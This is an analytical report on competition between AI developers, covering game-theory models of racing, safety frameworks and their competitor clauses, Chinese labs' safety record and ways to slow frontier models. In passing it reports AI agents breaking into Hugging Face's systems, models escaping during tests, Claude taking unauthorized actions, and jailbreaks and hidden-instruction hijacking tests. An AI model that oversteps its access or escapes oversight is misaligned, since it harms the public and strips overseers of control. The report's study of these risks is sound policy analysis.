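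If the risk of disaster is below a third, both developers do better when both are unsafe, and a safety rule would slow their progress. If the risk is above about 78%, safety is the better choice even for a developer that thinks its rival is as likely to be unsafe as safe, so a rule adds little. Between those levels, each developer is tempted to be unsafe although both would be better off if both were safe, and a rule helps both. These thresholds don't account for bystanders, who may have good reason to want a rule at much lower risk.

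### Prisoner's dilemma or stag hunt

People who oppose slowing down often describe the race as a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side does better by racing no matter what the other does, even though both would prefer that neither raced. In another game, the stag hunt, each side prefers to slow down if the other does, and races only because it fears the other won't.

The same contest can be either game, depending on how likely racing is to cause a disaster. Suppose each country values winning without a disaster at 10, slowing together at 6, losing without a disaster at 1, and a disaster at 0. If both race, each is equally likely to win. In the first table, the chance of disaster is 20% if one country races and 40% if both do. The American payoff comes first in each pair.

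| Prisoner's dilemma | China slows | China races |
|---|---|---|
| US slows | 6, 6 | 0.8, 8 |
| US races | 8, 0.8 | 3.3, 3.3 |

If China slows, the United States gets 8 by racing and 6 by slowing. If China races, the United States gets 3.3 by racing and 0.8 by slowing. The United States should therefore race either way. The same is true for China, so both race and get 3.3, though both would get 6 if they both slowed.

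In the second table, the values are the same, but the chance of disaster is 50% if one country races and 80% if both do.

| Stag hunt | China slows | China races |
|---|---|---|
| US slows | 6, 6 | 0.5, 5 |
| US races | 5, 0.5 | 1.1, 1.1 |

Now the United States should slow if China does, because a 50% chance of total victory (worth 10) is worth less than a safe draw (worth 6). It should still race if China races. Its best response to China slowing changes when the risk of racing alone passes 40%, since a 60% chance of 10 is worth the same as a certain 6.

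Reassurance can work in the stag hunt but not in the prisoner's dilemma, where the United States has no reason to slow even if it is certain that China will. Slowing becomes worthwhile there only if the payoffs change, for example through a threat to race in reply or a penalty for whoever breaks a deal. In the stag hunt, the United States does better by slowing if it thinks the chance of China slowing is above 37.5%. Inspections, open research and a first step by one side can all raise that estimate.

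Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that superintelligence creates a trust dilemma, or stag hunt. The usual case for racing rests on the assumptions that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage and that states put survival first. Katzke and Futerman reply that, under those assumptions, a race raises the risk of war between great powers, of losing control of the AI, and of undermining liberal democracy at home. A state that cares most about surviving should therefore prefer cooperation.

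*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) reaches the opposite result by giving each country a payoff equal to its own capability minus a multiple of its rival's. That payoff leaves out the harm from a disaster, so racing always looks best. The prisoner's dilemma is therefore more an assumption than a finding, though it may describe how some officials think. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a set of tests for AI models, treats capability races as prisoner's dilemmas and the adoption of safe practices as a stag hunt.

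Each country acts on its own estimate of the danger, and these estimates may differ. If Washington puts the risk of racing alone at 20% and Beijing puts it at 50%, Beijing would slow down if Washington credibly promised to do the same, but Washington wouldn't keep that promise. Evidence about the danger could then do more to persuade Washington to slow down than evidence about China's intentions. Some company leaders already talk as if they were in a stag hunt. *Racing to Ruin* (2026), by the economists Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh, reports that in January 2026 Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind was asked whether he would advocate a pause if every competitor also paused, and he answered "I think so." Amodei agreed but doubted that anyone could enforce such a pause.

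### When rivals can watch and respond

Both tables describe a one-time choice, but AI developers can change speed at any time and react to each other. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) provides the strongest recent model of this. Two companies each choose a speed between 0 and 1, while safety knowledge improves at a constant rate *g*. The risk of disaster is zero until the more capable company gets ahead of safety knowledge. A company's profit grows at rate α with its own capability and shrinks at rate β with its rival's.

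The result depends on the effective hazard, a single number that summarises how dangerous racing is:

- Below (1 − *g*)(α − β), racing is stable and lasting joint restraint is not.
- Between that level and (1 − *g*)α, both racing and restraint are stable.
- Above (1 − *g*)α, restraint is stable and a race in which both always go at full speed is not.

In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, α is 2, β is 1 and *g* is one half, so the limits are 0.5 and 1, and the hazard of 0.9 is in the middle range. Both companies would earn more by pacing together, but a leader that slows down while its rival keeps racing earns 0.3396 per unit of its starting profit, compared with 0.3448 if it races from the start, so this is again a stag hunt. At low hazard, both companies prefer racing and face no dilemma. The public could still be much worse off, because the companies count only their own lost profits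 as the cost of a disaster.

Secrecy makes restraint harder. Fudenberg and Koh assume a delay between when a developer builds a new model and when anyone else sees it. In the middle range, restraint can then survive only if the delay is short enough, because a long delay lets a company that cheats build a lasting lead before its rival notices. This supports Amodei's proposal to put outside evaluators inside companies. It is also the opposite of Armstrong and colleagues' warning about information. The results differ because the teams in Armstrong and colleagues' model choose only once, so they can't use what they learn to reward restraint. Fudenberg and Koh think their results might also apply to competition between the United States and China.

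Trust matters as well as visibility. In *Racing to Ruin*, each company suspects that its rival may be a type that never stops. If the suspicion is strong, both race until disaster. If it is moderate, they may stop at once or never stop. Faster detection can at first make matters worse, because each company then loses less by waiting for the other to stop.

*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) applies this kind of reasoning to two countries. The follower starts six months behind, gets 81% of its initial progress from the leader's advances, and needs 12 months to catch a leader that stops completely. Gan took the 12-month figure from the AI Futures Project, so it doesn't independently confirm that project's estimate. During a pause, both countries keep adding chips, which either could use to cheat. After two years, a follower that secretly resumed work would need only 5.7 months to catch up.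 In Gan's example, both countries have reason to keep a pause for about 19 months, or about 32 if monitoring costs half as much. Even then, racing by both countries remains a stable outcome.

### Assumptions that may fail

Nearly all these models assume that safety work reduces speed, but the reduction may be small. *Racing to the Precipice* assumes that each unit of safety reduces capability by one unit. If the loss is only half a unit, the same derivation gives the leader a safety level of 2Δ/*e*, so with a lead (Δ) of 0.3 and enmity (*e*) of 1, the leader's safety level is 0.6 instead of 0.3. Safety methods that halved the loss of capability would therefore help as much as doubling the lead, without making anyone more hostile.

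However, developers might take more risk if safety becomes easier to achieve. *Safety Not Guaranteed* describes cases in which making a dangerous technology safer leads countries to use it when they otherwise would not have. In Gan's model of competing companies, a rule that raises safety research from 5% to 25% of compute lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 54%, but the companies offset part of the benefit by moving compute from serving customers to capability research.

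Customers may also reward safety. Rinehart (2026) argues in *AI Has Been A Race to the Bottom, Towards Alignment* that pressure to release new models has given companies powerful incentives to build better alignment tools. This is plausible for faults that customers notice, such as a model ignoring instructions or deleting files. It is much less plausible for a rare catastrophe, or for a model that behaves well until it has a chance to misbehave, because customers can't detect these risks before buying.

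Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, find that competition can make companies deploy too early, because going first is an advantage, but can also make them wait to learn from their rivals' experiments. Chinese developers learn a great deal from American models, so they may have some reason to let American companies discover the dangers first.

Finally, a disaster may not hurt everyone equally. Suppose the leader's disaster left the follower with a payoff of 0.5 instead of 0. The follower would then be more willing to let the leader take the risk, and with a lead of 0.3 and enmity of 1, the leader's safety would rise from 0.3 to 0.53. This assumption might fit a model that wrecks its own developer's systems, but not one that escapes and spreads across the internet.

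## Checking whether competition has reduced safety effort

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, developers with close rivals take fewer precautions. Mills (2026), in *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox*, similarly reports that industry insiders think the race between labs, companies and countries may be impossible to reconcile with safety. They could be right, but most of the numbers needed to test this are private.

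### What would count as evidence

A company can do more safety work every year and still fall behind, because its models become more dangerous and its other work grows faster. Suppose a company triples its research compute and cuts safety's share of it from 9% to 6%. Its safety researchers then have twice as much compute but a smaller share of the total, so it would be truthful for the company to say it has doubled its effort and for a critic to say it has downgraded safety. Neither figure shows whether the effort is enough for the new models.

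| Kind of evidence | Public? | What outsiders can see |
|---|---|---|
| Spending on safety | Hardly at all | No figures that allow a comparison between companies |
| Safety staff | Hardly at all | Mostly resignations and dismissals |
| Safety's share of compute | Rarely | About 6% at Anthropic, for one week |
| Length of testing | Occasionally | Dates for a few models |
| Published evaluations | Yes | Which developers publish them, and on which risks |
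| Commitments | Yes | Each version of a company's policy |

The compute figure comes from a set of indicators that Anthropic proposed in September 2026. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) reports that safety work used about 6% of Anthropic's research and development compute from July 13 to 20, half as much as research done by AI itself used. One week can't show a trend, and the figure misses safety work that relies more on people than on compute. Anthropic writes in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that it would expect its numbers to shift if developers coordinated on pacing. That suggests competition affects how Anthropic divides its compute, though the company doesn't say by how much.

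Written commitments are the best record available, because companies publish them, date them and often explain why they changed them.

### Clauses that depend on what rivals do

Most leading American developers have a safety framework, a document that lists the dangerous abilities they test for and the safeguards they require once a model has them. Anthropic published the first in September 2023. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company promised to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of danger. Since then, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic have all added provisions about competitors to their frameworks.

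In April 2025, OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework to say that if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, "we may adjust our requirements". OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment, and conclude that it didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also promised to keep its own safeguards "at a level more protective". These conditions rule out an unannounced race to the bottom, but OpenAI alone decides whether it has met them. Its August 2026 account of its safeguards describes only stricter ones and gives no sign that it has used the clause.

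Google DeepMind compares itself with rivals when it decides how much risk to accept. Under its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), the company considers the abilities and safeguards of other public models before it releases a model that could help attackers. If equally capable models have few safeguards, it reasons, "the marginal risk added by our external deployment is likely low". It can also accept less protection for its weights than it normally recommends, provided others protect similar models no better. Google DeepMind (2025) had already called security a collective-action problem, in which one company's precautions achieve much less if the others don't take them.

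The argument from marginal risk can be reasonable for a single company but is dangerous when a whole industry acts on it. Suppose five companies offer equally capable models, and a criminal needs only one without safeguards. Once one company drops its safeguards, each of the other four can correctly say that its own now prevent very few crimes. If all four drop theirs too, no company can restore protection by itself.

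A Chinese open-weight model could start this sequence, because anyone can remove its safeguards. But Google DeepMind's argument applies only to models of similar ability, and the best Chinese models are probably six to nine months behind the best American ones. An American company therefore couldn't honestly cite a Chinese model to justify releasing its newest model without safeguards, though it could if the gap shrank to a few weeks.

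Anthropic went furthest in weakening its commitments, partly because it had promised the most. In February 2026 it gave up its commitment to keep the risk from its own models acceptable whatever other developers did. Its current *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates the company's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, and admits of the recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". Anthropic argues that if one developer paused while others carried on, the least careful developers would set the pace and the careful ones would lose the ability to do safety research. PC Gamer quotes Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, as telling Time that unilateral commitments didn't make sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

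This is the clearest case of a developer weakening a safety commitment and naming competition as the reason. However, Anthropic writes that the situation it fears "has not yet arisen". It dropped the promise because it expected a race, before it had to choose between pausing and falling behind.

The replacement promises depend on where competitors stand:

- If Anthropic has a model that could automate AI research or dramatically speed it up, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor soon will, it will delay until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained. It will stop delaying if "we no longer believe we have a significant lead".
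- If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or soon to have one, has contained the risk, it will match or exceed their precautions for its own models of that kind, and delay until it does.
- If a competitor adopts a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, it will make a significant effort to match it, but won't necessarily delay.

The first promise closely resembles what the leader does in Armstrong and colleagues' model, where it uses its lead, but no more than its lead, for safety. Neither promise to delay covers a close race with at least one careless competitor, the situation Anthropic said it was preparing for. Anthropic says it would still strongly consider pausing in cases the list doesn't cover.

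The revision also requires Anthropic to publish a report on its models' risks every three to six months. If a report on its most capable models leaves out important information, an outside reviewer must see a fuller version. If a decision to go ahead relies heavily on an argument from marginal risk, the board and an independent trust must approve the decision, whereas other decisions need approval only from the chief executive and a designated safety officer. These are useful checks on how Anthropic decides, but none requires it to stop. Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many close observers think Anthropic broke its word.

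Anthropic gave reasons unrelated to rivals for some changes to the policy. In October 2024 it lengthened the interval between full assessments from three months to six, saying that the shorter interval forced staff to keep running tests when they should have been improving them. In May 2025 it stopped requiring one of its security standards to withstand sophisticated insiders, saying that the models covered by the standard didn't warrant that protection. Both explanations are plausible, but a company in a hurry would give the same ones, and outsiders can't tell whether competition influenced the changes.

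### Shorter tests

Reports of shortened testing mostly concern OpenAI. When it revised its safety framework in April 2025, it was already facing criticism for shortening its safety tests and for releasing GPT-4.1 without the usual safety report, according to Particle.news' *OpenAI Updates Safety Framework to Allow Adjustments Based on Competitor Actions*. The revision made previously required tests of a model's ability to spread disinformation optional, Fortune (2025) reports.

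The known durations don't confirm the criticism that testing got shorter, because the six months for GPT-4 were internal use and the three weeks for GPT-5 were outside testing.

Even a real fall in testing time doesn't necessarily mean that testing has got worse. OpenAI now uses more automated evaluations, which can do in hours what once took people weeks. Short schedules do the most harm to tests that automation can't speed up, such as trials of whether amateurs given a model can complete dangerous laboratory work. To judge whether testing has got worse, outsiders would need to know which tests a company skipped, and companies have little reason to disclose this.

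### Independent grades

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) is the most thorough outside comparison. Seven academics and policy experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using public documents and questionnaire answers from five of the companies. Scores run from 0 to 4.3.

| Company | Country | Winter 2025 | Summer 2026 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | US | C+ | C+ | 2.66 |
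| OpenAI | US | C+ | C | 2.28 |
| Google DeepMind | US | C | C | 2.01 |
| Meta | US | D | D+ | 1.32 |
| Z.ai | China | D | D− | 0.88 |
| Alibaba Cloud | China | D− | D− | 0.87 |
| xAI | US | D | F | 0.65 |
| DeepSeek | China | D | F | 0.47 |
| Mistral | France | – | F | 0.33 |

Of the eight companies graded both times, four received lower grades the second time, one received a higher grade and three stayed the same. The reviewers found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or abandoned promises to pause unilaterally, in some cases by making them depend on what competitors do. They called this a "moving goalpost". Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) presents the report as a sign that the voluntary system is eroding before governments have replaced it with anything durable.

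A fall of one grade in six months is weak evidence that a company is doing less on safety. The institute added two indicators, on safety incidents and military use, and reviewers weigh the evidence as they see fit. They also grade against an absolute standard, so a company whose models become more dangerous may need to do more just to keep its grade. The institute has its own views, and counts endorsement of an October 2025 statement on superintelligence in a company's favour. It stopped collecting evidence on June 3, before OpenAI tightened its monitoring and DeepSeek published a risk policy.

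In the ranking, the three leading American companies average 2.3, Meta and xAI about 1.0, and the three Chinese companies 0.7. Meta and xAI therefore score much closer to the Chinese companies than to the American leaders. This fits the prediction that followers take fewer precautions than leaders, but the gap could also exist because the leaders have more money and larger safety teams.

### Admissions that safety lags capability

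In 2026, developers acknowledged serious gaps in safety. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) disclosed that the company had concentrated its monitoring on the training runs and internal uses it considered riskiest, and had not monitored other runs in which models could use tools. Anthropic's scaling policy says the company expects to lead the industry in reducing the risks of models that can automate AI research, but "cannot unilaterally make guarantees" about how safe those models will be. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers gave no company better than a D+ for its plans to prevent a catastrophe.

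David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, resigned in October and wrote that AI companies "aren't being nearly careful enough". In *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*, Mowshowitz points out that Robinson isn't especially worried about human extinction and based his criticism on more ordinary dangers. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic's culture is better than OpenAI's, but that many Anthropic employees still underestimate the problem.

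This is strong evidence that safety work is behind where it should be. It is weaker evidence that competition is the cause, because alignment is an unsolved scientific problem and a company without rivals might be behind too. The gap in OpenAI's monitoring comes closest to a sign of haste, because the company extended monitoring to far more of its training within weeks of the incident and so evidently already knew how.

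### Safety practice at Chinese developers

According to Anthropic, only three of 13 leading Chinese developers had published any safety evaluation results in 2025, and none had published any on chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear risks. A company may test privately and publish nothing, so the count measures openness better than effort. When Z.ai released GLM-5.2 in June 2026, it made detailed claims about coding but still gave no results on cyber abilities, safeguards or resistance to attack.

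In tests by outsiders, some Chinese models have refused harmful requests less often than American models. In a 2025 test, DeepSeek's R1-0528, an update of R1, complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, against 8% for American models. The test used attackers' prompts designed to defeat safeguards. Anthropic says later models follow the same pattern and cites an independent assessment from April 2026, in which Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 refused requests related to weapons of mass destruction far less often than American frontier models did.

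The results for GLM-5.2 are more mixed. CAISI gave it 30 requests with an openly malicious purpose, such as help with sabotage, and it refused most of them even when testers used published tricks for getting round safeguards. It never refused on ten tasks that involved building working attacks on software with no stated malicious purpose. It answered sensitive biology questions less often than other Chinese models, but much more often than American ones. It was also harder than other open-weight models to hijack with instructions hidden in an email or document it was reading.

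The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports that GLM-5.2 did worse in tests by SaferAI, a non-profit that assesses AI risk. The model refused none of the cyberattack or biology tasks, while Claude Opus 4.7 refused so many that SaferAI couldn't finish the cyber test. The two sets of results are probably compatible, because Z.ai seems to have trained the model to recognise requests that sound criminal, and a skilled attacker can word requests so that they don't.

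These comparisons exaggerate the difference in effort. CAISI ran GLM-5.2 on its own servers, without any filters Z.ai may add to its service, and compared it with American models whose filters were switched on. That is the right way to measure the danger of published weights, because anyone who downloads them can run them without filters. But it leaves out any precautions Z.ai takes in its own service. American models have failures too. Another non-profit, Far.ai, found hundreds of ways to get round the safeguards of xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, each of which worked on a wide range of requests.

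China also does more safety work than its companies' record suggests. Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation that follows Chinese AI safety, keeps a database of Chinese papers on frontier safety, and ChinaTalk's *China's AI Safety Money Problem* describes this technical research as still growing. About a tenth of the papers come from Shanghai AI Lab, a state-backed institute that released a safety platform this year. Its head also chairs the working group that writes China's AI safety standards. China's counterpart to the British and American testing institutes is less substantial, because it is a network of people employed at other institutions.

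Research at a state institute doesn't make Kimi or GLM safer unless companies use it. But the companies have begun to act. Moonshot left cyber-related data out of K3.1 Pro's training, and DeepSeek's December policy allows it to withhold dangerous weights. The policy's limits depend on what rivals have released, a weakness it shares with the American frameworks.

### Rivals in China and rivals at home

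None of the three American competitor clauses mentions China. OpenAI wrote about "another frontier AI developer", and Anthropic writes about competitors in general. The companies best placed to overtake an American leader that slows down are also American. If Anthropic paused for three months, it would worry first about OpenAI, Google and Meta, which all have models ahead of China's best and would still be competing with it if every Chinese developer closed.

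The dates don't establish whether Chinese competition prompted these changes. OpenAI adopted its clause three months after DeepSeek released R1, which is consistent with alarm about China, but OpenAI also had close American rivals at the time. Anthropic changed its policy in February 2026, between the two Chinese releases that caused the most alarm.

Chinese developers put pressure on American companies' revenue. Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem* quotes Max von Thun of the Open Markets Institute, an anti-monopoly group, as saying that OpenAI and Anthropic "don't have huge moats" and are vulnerable to cheaper models. A company that expects to lose customers may well release models faster and spend less on work customers don't notice. But von Thun worries that such companies might use safety rules to keep competitors out. If so, cheap Chinese models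 would lead American companies to talk more about safety.

China probably affects American safety effort most through politics, by discouraging rules that could keep American companies from cutting corners to compete with each other. A rule that bound every American developer would protect each of them from being undercut by the others. Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, blames the lack of regulation for the companies' poor grades, according to Fortune (2025). One of the most common arguments against such rules is that they would help China, and David Sacks used it within days of Kimi K3's launch.

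Some evidence suggests that rules help. In May 2026 OpenAI (2026) published a second framework to show how it meets California's law on frontier AI and the European Union's code of practice. The Future of Life Institute noted that five American developers published or updated fuller frameworks as legal deadlines approached. However, a law can make companies document their safety practices without making them more careful, and Mistral, which is based in the EU, came last in the index.

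Anthropic's prediction that close Chinese rivals would lead companies to skip prudent testing is plausible and consistent with the theory. But Anthropic wants stricter chip controls, and its May paper gives no example of an American developer that shortened its tests because of a Chinese release.

### Chips, openness and Chinese rules

Shortages of chips and money could explain why Chinese developers do less safety work, even without rivalry with the United States. Safety work uses chips. OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring takes about 20% of the compute used to run the models it watches. A company that has to turn away customers for lack of servers, as Moonshot did in July, would find that much compute very hard to spare. Money is also tight. Z.ai's revenue in 2025 was $105 million, which has to cover everything from training to salaries.

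Neither shortage explains the whole difference. Once a company has run a test, publishing the results takes almost no resources. xAI, which faces no export controls, still got an F, and the reviewers found no evidence that it had a meaningful safety team.

Publishing a model's weights gives a developer less reason to invest in safeguards. A company that sells access to a closed model can add filters, watch for abuse and ban users. A company that publishes weights has to build its safeguards into the model, where anyone with modest skill can remove them. The same spending on refusals therefore gives Z.ai less protection than it gives Anthropic. This is a better excuse for weak safeguards than for releasing the weights without first testing what the model can do.

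China's rules also influence which risks developers work on. Graham Webster of Stanford University told reporters that the rules target political content and social stability more than catastrophic cyber or biological misuse. A Chinese developer therefore has a legal reason to stop its model from discussing forbidden subjects, but much less reason to test whether it could help someone make a pathogen. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers thought the Chinese companies' grades mainly reflected state regulation rather than the companies' own initiatives. They described leaving the most extreme risks to the government as "complete passivity".

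Chinese AI companies also have few independent critics. ChinaTalk argues that the main obstacle to safety work in China is a lack of money, not ideology. Chinese charities received about $21 billion in 2023, compared with $557 billion in the United States, and a 2016 law made it much harder for foreign donors to fund Chinese groups. ChinaTalk estimates that Western philanthropists spend $250–600 million a year on AI safety, while independent groups in China have almost nothing. Philanthropy funds much of the outside scrutiny that American companies face and Chinese ones mostly don't, though it wouldn't pay for Moonshot's tests.

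If Chinese developers neglect safety only to catch up, an American slowdown might let them be more careful. If they neglect it because they lack money, chips and legal obligations, a slowdown would change little, and better Chinese rules would do more.

### The race to the top

Some people in the industry believe competition can also raise standards. Amodei calls this the race to the top and gives it as a reason for Anthropic's existence. He argues that a company can attract talented staff and customers by showing that a precaution is practical, which pushes rivals to adopt it too. His main evidence comes from recruitment. When candidates tell him they chose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says that "almost without fail", those companies then become much more interested in the practice.

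This is one side's account, and Amodei has a company to promote. Companies can also become interested in a practice without adopting it. Amodei calls the race to the bottom "very real" and admits that the strategy works best for the leading company, although staying in the lead speeds up the whole field.

The spread of safety frameworks is better evidence. The testing organisation METR proposed the idea in 2023, and Anthropic tried it first that September. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* later counted twelve developers with such frameworks. According to GovAI, the frameworks became a basis for laws in California, New York and the European Union. One company's voluntary promise thus helped to create obligations for its rivals during years of intense competition.

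But companies can copy exemptions as easily as precautions. OpenAI added an exemption tied to competitors' actions to its framework in 2025, and by the spring of 2026 Anthropic and Google DeepMind had each added their own version. Nobody has shown that one copied another. Still, a company loses fewer recruits by abandoning a promise after its rivals have done so than by being the first.

Safeguards on the best models have improved too. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* compares two models released six months apart and finds that experts needed 40 times as much effort to get round the newer one's safeguards for certain malicious requests. The institute also found weaknesses in every system it tested, and large differences between companies' safeguards. Competition may have helped, because businesses don't want models that criminals can easily exploit, but it can't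 have been strong enough to make every company protect its models equally well.

The most expensive recent safety improvement came only after the Hugging Face incident, when OpenAI began requiring monitoring for all reinforcement learning and evaluations in which its stronger models use tools. Staff must now pause the work if they can't rule out a serious breach within 30 minutes of an alert. OpenAI says tighter security has brought great costs and delays to its research. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) links OpenAI's disclosure to growing scrutiny of companies whose models had escaped during tests.

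OpenAI's framework also had some effect. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* classified Astra as the company's first model to reach the framework's critical level for cyber ability, which meant that it needed stronger safeguards. Astra's rate of misbehaviour on one internal test was 3.4%, down from 18.8% for the previous model, though its written reasoning was harder to monitor. OpenAI did all this in a close race, apparently because it was more concerned about a serious accident than about losing its lead. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that competition always reduces safety effort.

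The Future of Life Institute is trying to create some of the pressure for safety that an accident would create. It publishes companies' grades because it thinks competition rewards profit over safety, and it hopes embarrassment will push them toward safety. Meta, which rose from sixth place to fourth after publishing a more detailed framework, may have responded to this pressure. xAI fell from fourth to seventh, which suggests that poor grades don't bother some companies.

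### What the evidence can establish

The documents show that competition has made safety promises conditional. Anthropic cites competition as its reason for dropping an unconditional promise, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind have reserved the option to do less on safety if other developers do. Even if none of the three has done less so far, outsiders can no longer rely on them to stop while their competitors continue.

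Whether competition has reduced the safety work itself is still unknown. Answering that requires knowing what the same companies would have done without close rivals, and nobody has observed a frontier developer in that position. The companies' own explanations can't settle the question, because a developer that didn't want to pause anyway would also find it convenient to blame its competitors.

Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that companies log every use of their chips and publish how much compute goes to improving capabilities, serving customers and other work. They warn that a company determined to cheat could mislabel its research under a simple version of the scheme, and estimate that extra auditing could limit the error to about 6%. That error would be small compared with the 66% of compute that goes to capabilities research in their example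 of a company that isn't pacing, but as large as the whole share of research compute that Anthropic reported for safety. The scheme could therefore detect a slowdown much more reliably than a cut in safety work.

The chip shortages in China offer a partial test. If Moonshot and Z.ai fall further behind in 2027, as their delayed models suggest they may, the pressure from China will ease while the rivalry between American companies continues. American developers that were hurrying because of China should then test their models for longer and give safety a larger share of their chips. If they don't, China was mostly an excuse for hurrying. To tell which happens, outsiders would need Anthropic to publish its 6% figure regularly and its rivals to publish theirs.

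## Choosing how to slow or restrict frontier models

American developers and officials tried several ways to restrict frontier models in 2026. Some keep dangerous abilities away from criminals and hostile governments, and others give people time to understand a model before it helps build the next one. Hardly any measure does both, so anyone judging a proposal has to know which danger it addresses.

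### Restricted release

Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic let more than 50 organisations use Mythos Preview to repair software before attackers had a comparable model. According to Tech Trenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford*, an unauthorised group reached the model on the day of the announcement, through a contractor's access to a supplier's systems. Adding partners protects more software, but a lapse by any one of them, or by their staff or suppliers, could expose the model.

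For Fable 5, Anthropic relied on classifiers instead of limiting access to approved users. Homeland Security News Wire's *Trump Administration Veers from the Rule of Law* quotes the company as calling these safeguards "substantially more effective" than any earlier ones. Within days of the release, Amazon researchers got the model to perform cybersecurity tasks that the safeguards should have blocked. Anthropic replied that other models on sale could do the same and that defenders do such work routinely. More than a hundred cybersecurity leaders made the same point in an open letter. They may well have been right about this bypass, which seems to have been narrow. But a company that sells a dangerous model behind classifiers has to find and close each bypass before attackers make much use of it.

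Restricting a model's release does little to reduce the US lead over China, because the developer keeps improving its models and Chinese companies get fewer answers to distil. Anthropic's restricted release mostly reduced its own revenue and weakened its position against OpenAI and Google.

### How long defenders had after Mythos Preview

A restriction on a closed model stops protecting anyone once a trailing developer releases an equally capable open-weight model. UK AISI describes the time before that release as a window for defenders to prepare.

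Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on April 7, 2026. scaling01 forecasts that Moonshot will match Mythos Preview's overall ability on December 23, 2026, or around June 2027 if the first model to match it is the delayed Kimi K4. That puts the gap between 8.6 and about 14 months. Waiting for open weights would probably add less than half a month, since Moonshot published K3's weights 11 days after launch and K3.1 Pro's after 12.

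Defenders did not have the same protection throughout:

- From April 7 to June 9, only selected organisations had authorised access to a model of this class from Anthropic.
- From June 9, anyone could buy Fable 5, but an attacker had to get past its classifiers.
- Once equally capable weights are out, an attacker can run them with no classifiers at all.

Anthropic's restrictions gave defenders about two months if Fable 5's classifiers don't hold, and 8.6 to 14 months if they do. Even the first two months were not fully secure, because OpenAI's GPT-5.5, also released in April, was another big jump in cyber ability.

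No Chinese model appears to have matched Mythos Preview's cyber skills by early December, eight months after it appeared. The four-to-seven-month lag that UK AISI reported for earlier models would have put an open-weight equivalent between early August and early November, so the institute was right to warn against applying that lag to the April models. Moonshot's Kimi K3 was far behind on cyber tests in July. The company deliberately limited the cyber skills of the newer K3.1 Pro, so it may be closer to Mythos Preview than its published model suggests.

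When the window closes, attacks may also become cheaper. UK AISI estimates that one long run of a simulated network attack cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro, though DeepSeek's model did not get as far.

Defenders benefit only if they install the repairs. Eight months is enough time for a browser that updates itself, but not for a hospital that updates its equipment once a year.

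### Delaying a finished model

Delaying a release gives testers more time with a finished model, which helps if the developer fixes the problems they find. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), Anthropic has stopped the general release of new frontier models until it gets better at flagging misuse. Tying the delay to a particular weakness makes more sense than choosing a date, though only Anthropic can tell when it has fixed the weakness.

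If ChinaTalk is right, such a delay reduces the lead little or not at all, but it protects only against misuse by outsiders. It does not reduce the risk of loss of control while the developer keeps building with the withheld model.

### Anthropic's delay to training

Anthropic's six-week delay to pretraining matters more for the work its staff do during it than for the time lost. Mynavi News reports that the company has moved dozens of technical employees, mainly from its reinforcement learning, pretraining and inference teams, to safety and related work, and is moving more than 100 others. It now trains and runs especially sensitive models only on computing clusters with tightly limited access. It is also revising its reinforcement learning environments and pretraining data to improve alignment.

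The company had done something similar earlier in the year, when it moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work. Each team had to meet security criteria before returning to product work, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026).

The AI Futures Project estimates that the training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days. If that is right, the delay would barely reduce the lead and would add almost no time, so its value would lie in what the reassigned staff achieve.

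Outsiders can't easily check Anthropic's account of the delay. Tech Trenches points out that nobody outside the company saw the original November date or will see the day training starts. Anthropic did disclose a delay of "more than a month" in the prospectus it filed on October 26. A false statement there would carry legal risk, so even this critic believes the schedule changed in some way. In June, Anthropic had offered to pause only if its competitors verifiably did the same. The November delay doesn't depend on competitors, but Anthropic alone decides when it ends. The company could answer much of the criticism by publishing its criteria for starting in January and letting an outsider confirm it met them.

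### Limits on using AI to build AI

Companies have used models for years to filter training data and speed up calculations on their chips. At the other extreme, a model could build its successor, which would build its own, without any person understanding the process. Amodei calls this full recursive self-improvement and wants a law to prevent it. The law would require a company to wait 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable model to improve future ones, and a government agency could extend the wait. Anthropic is trying the same idea with a 14-day wait.

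The rule would give people time to study a model before it influenced the next one, which addresses loss of control much more directly than a release delay does. But a company could weaken the rule by improving its models in steps too small to count as significant. The AI Futures Project's estimate assumes that the wait would cover every small improvement, an assumption Lifland calls generous.

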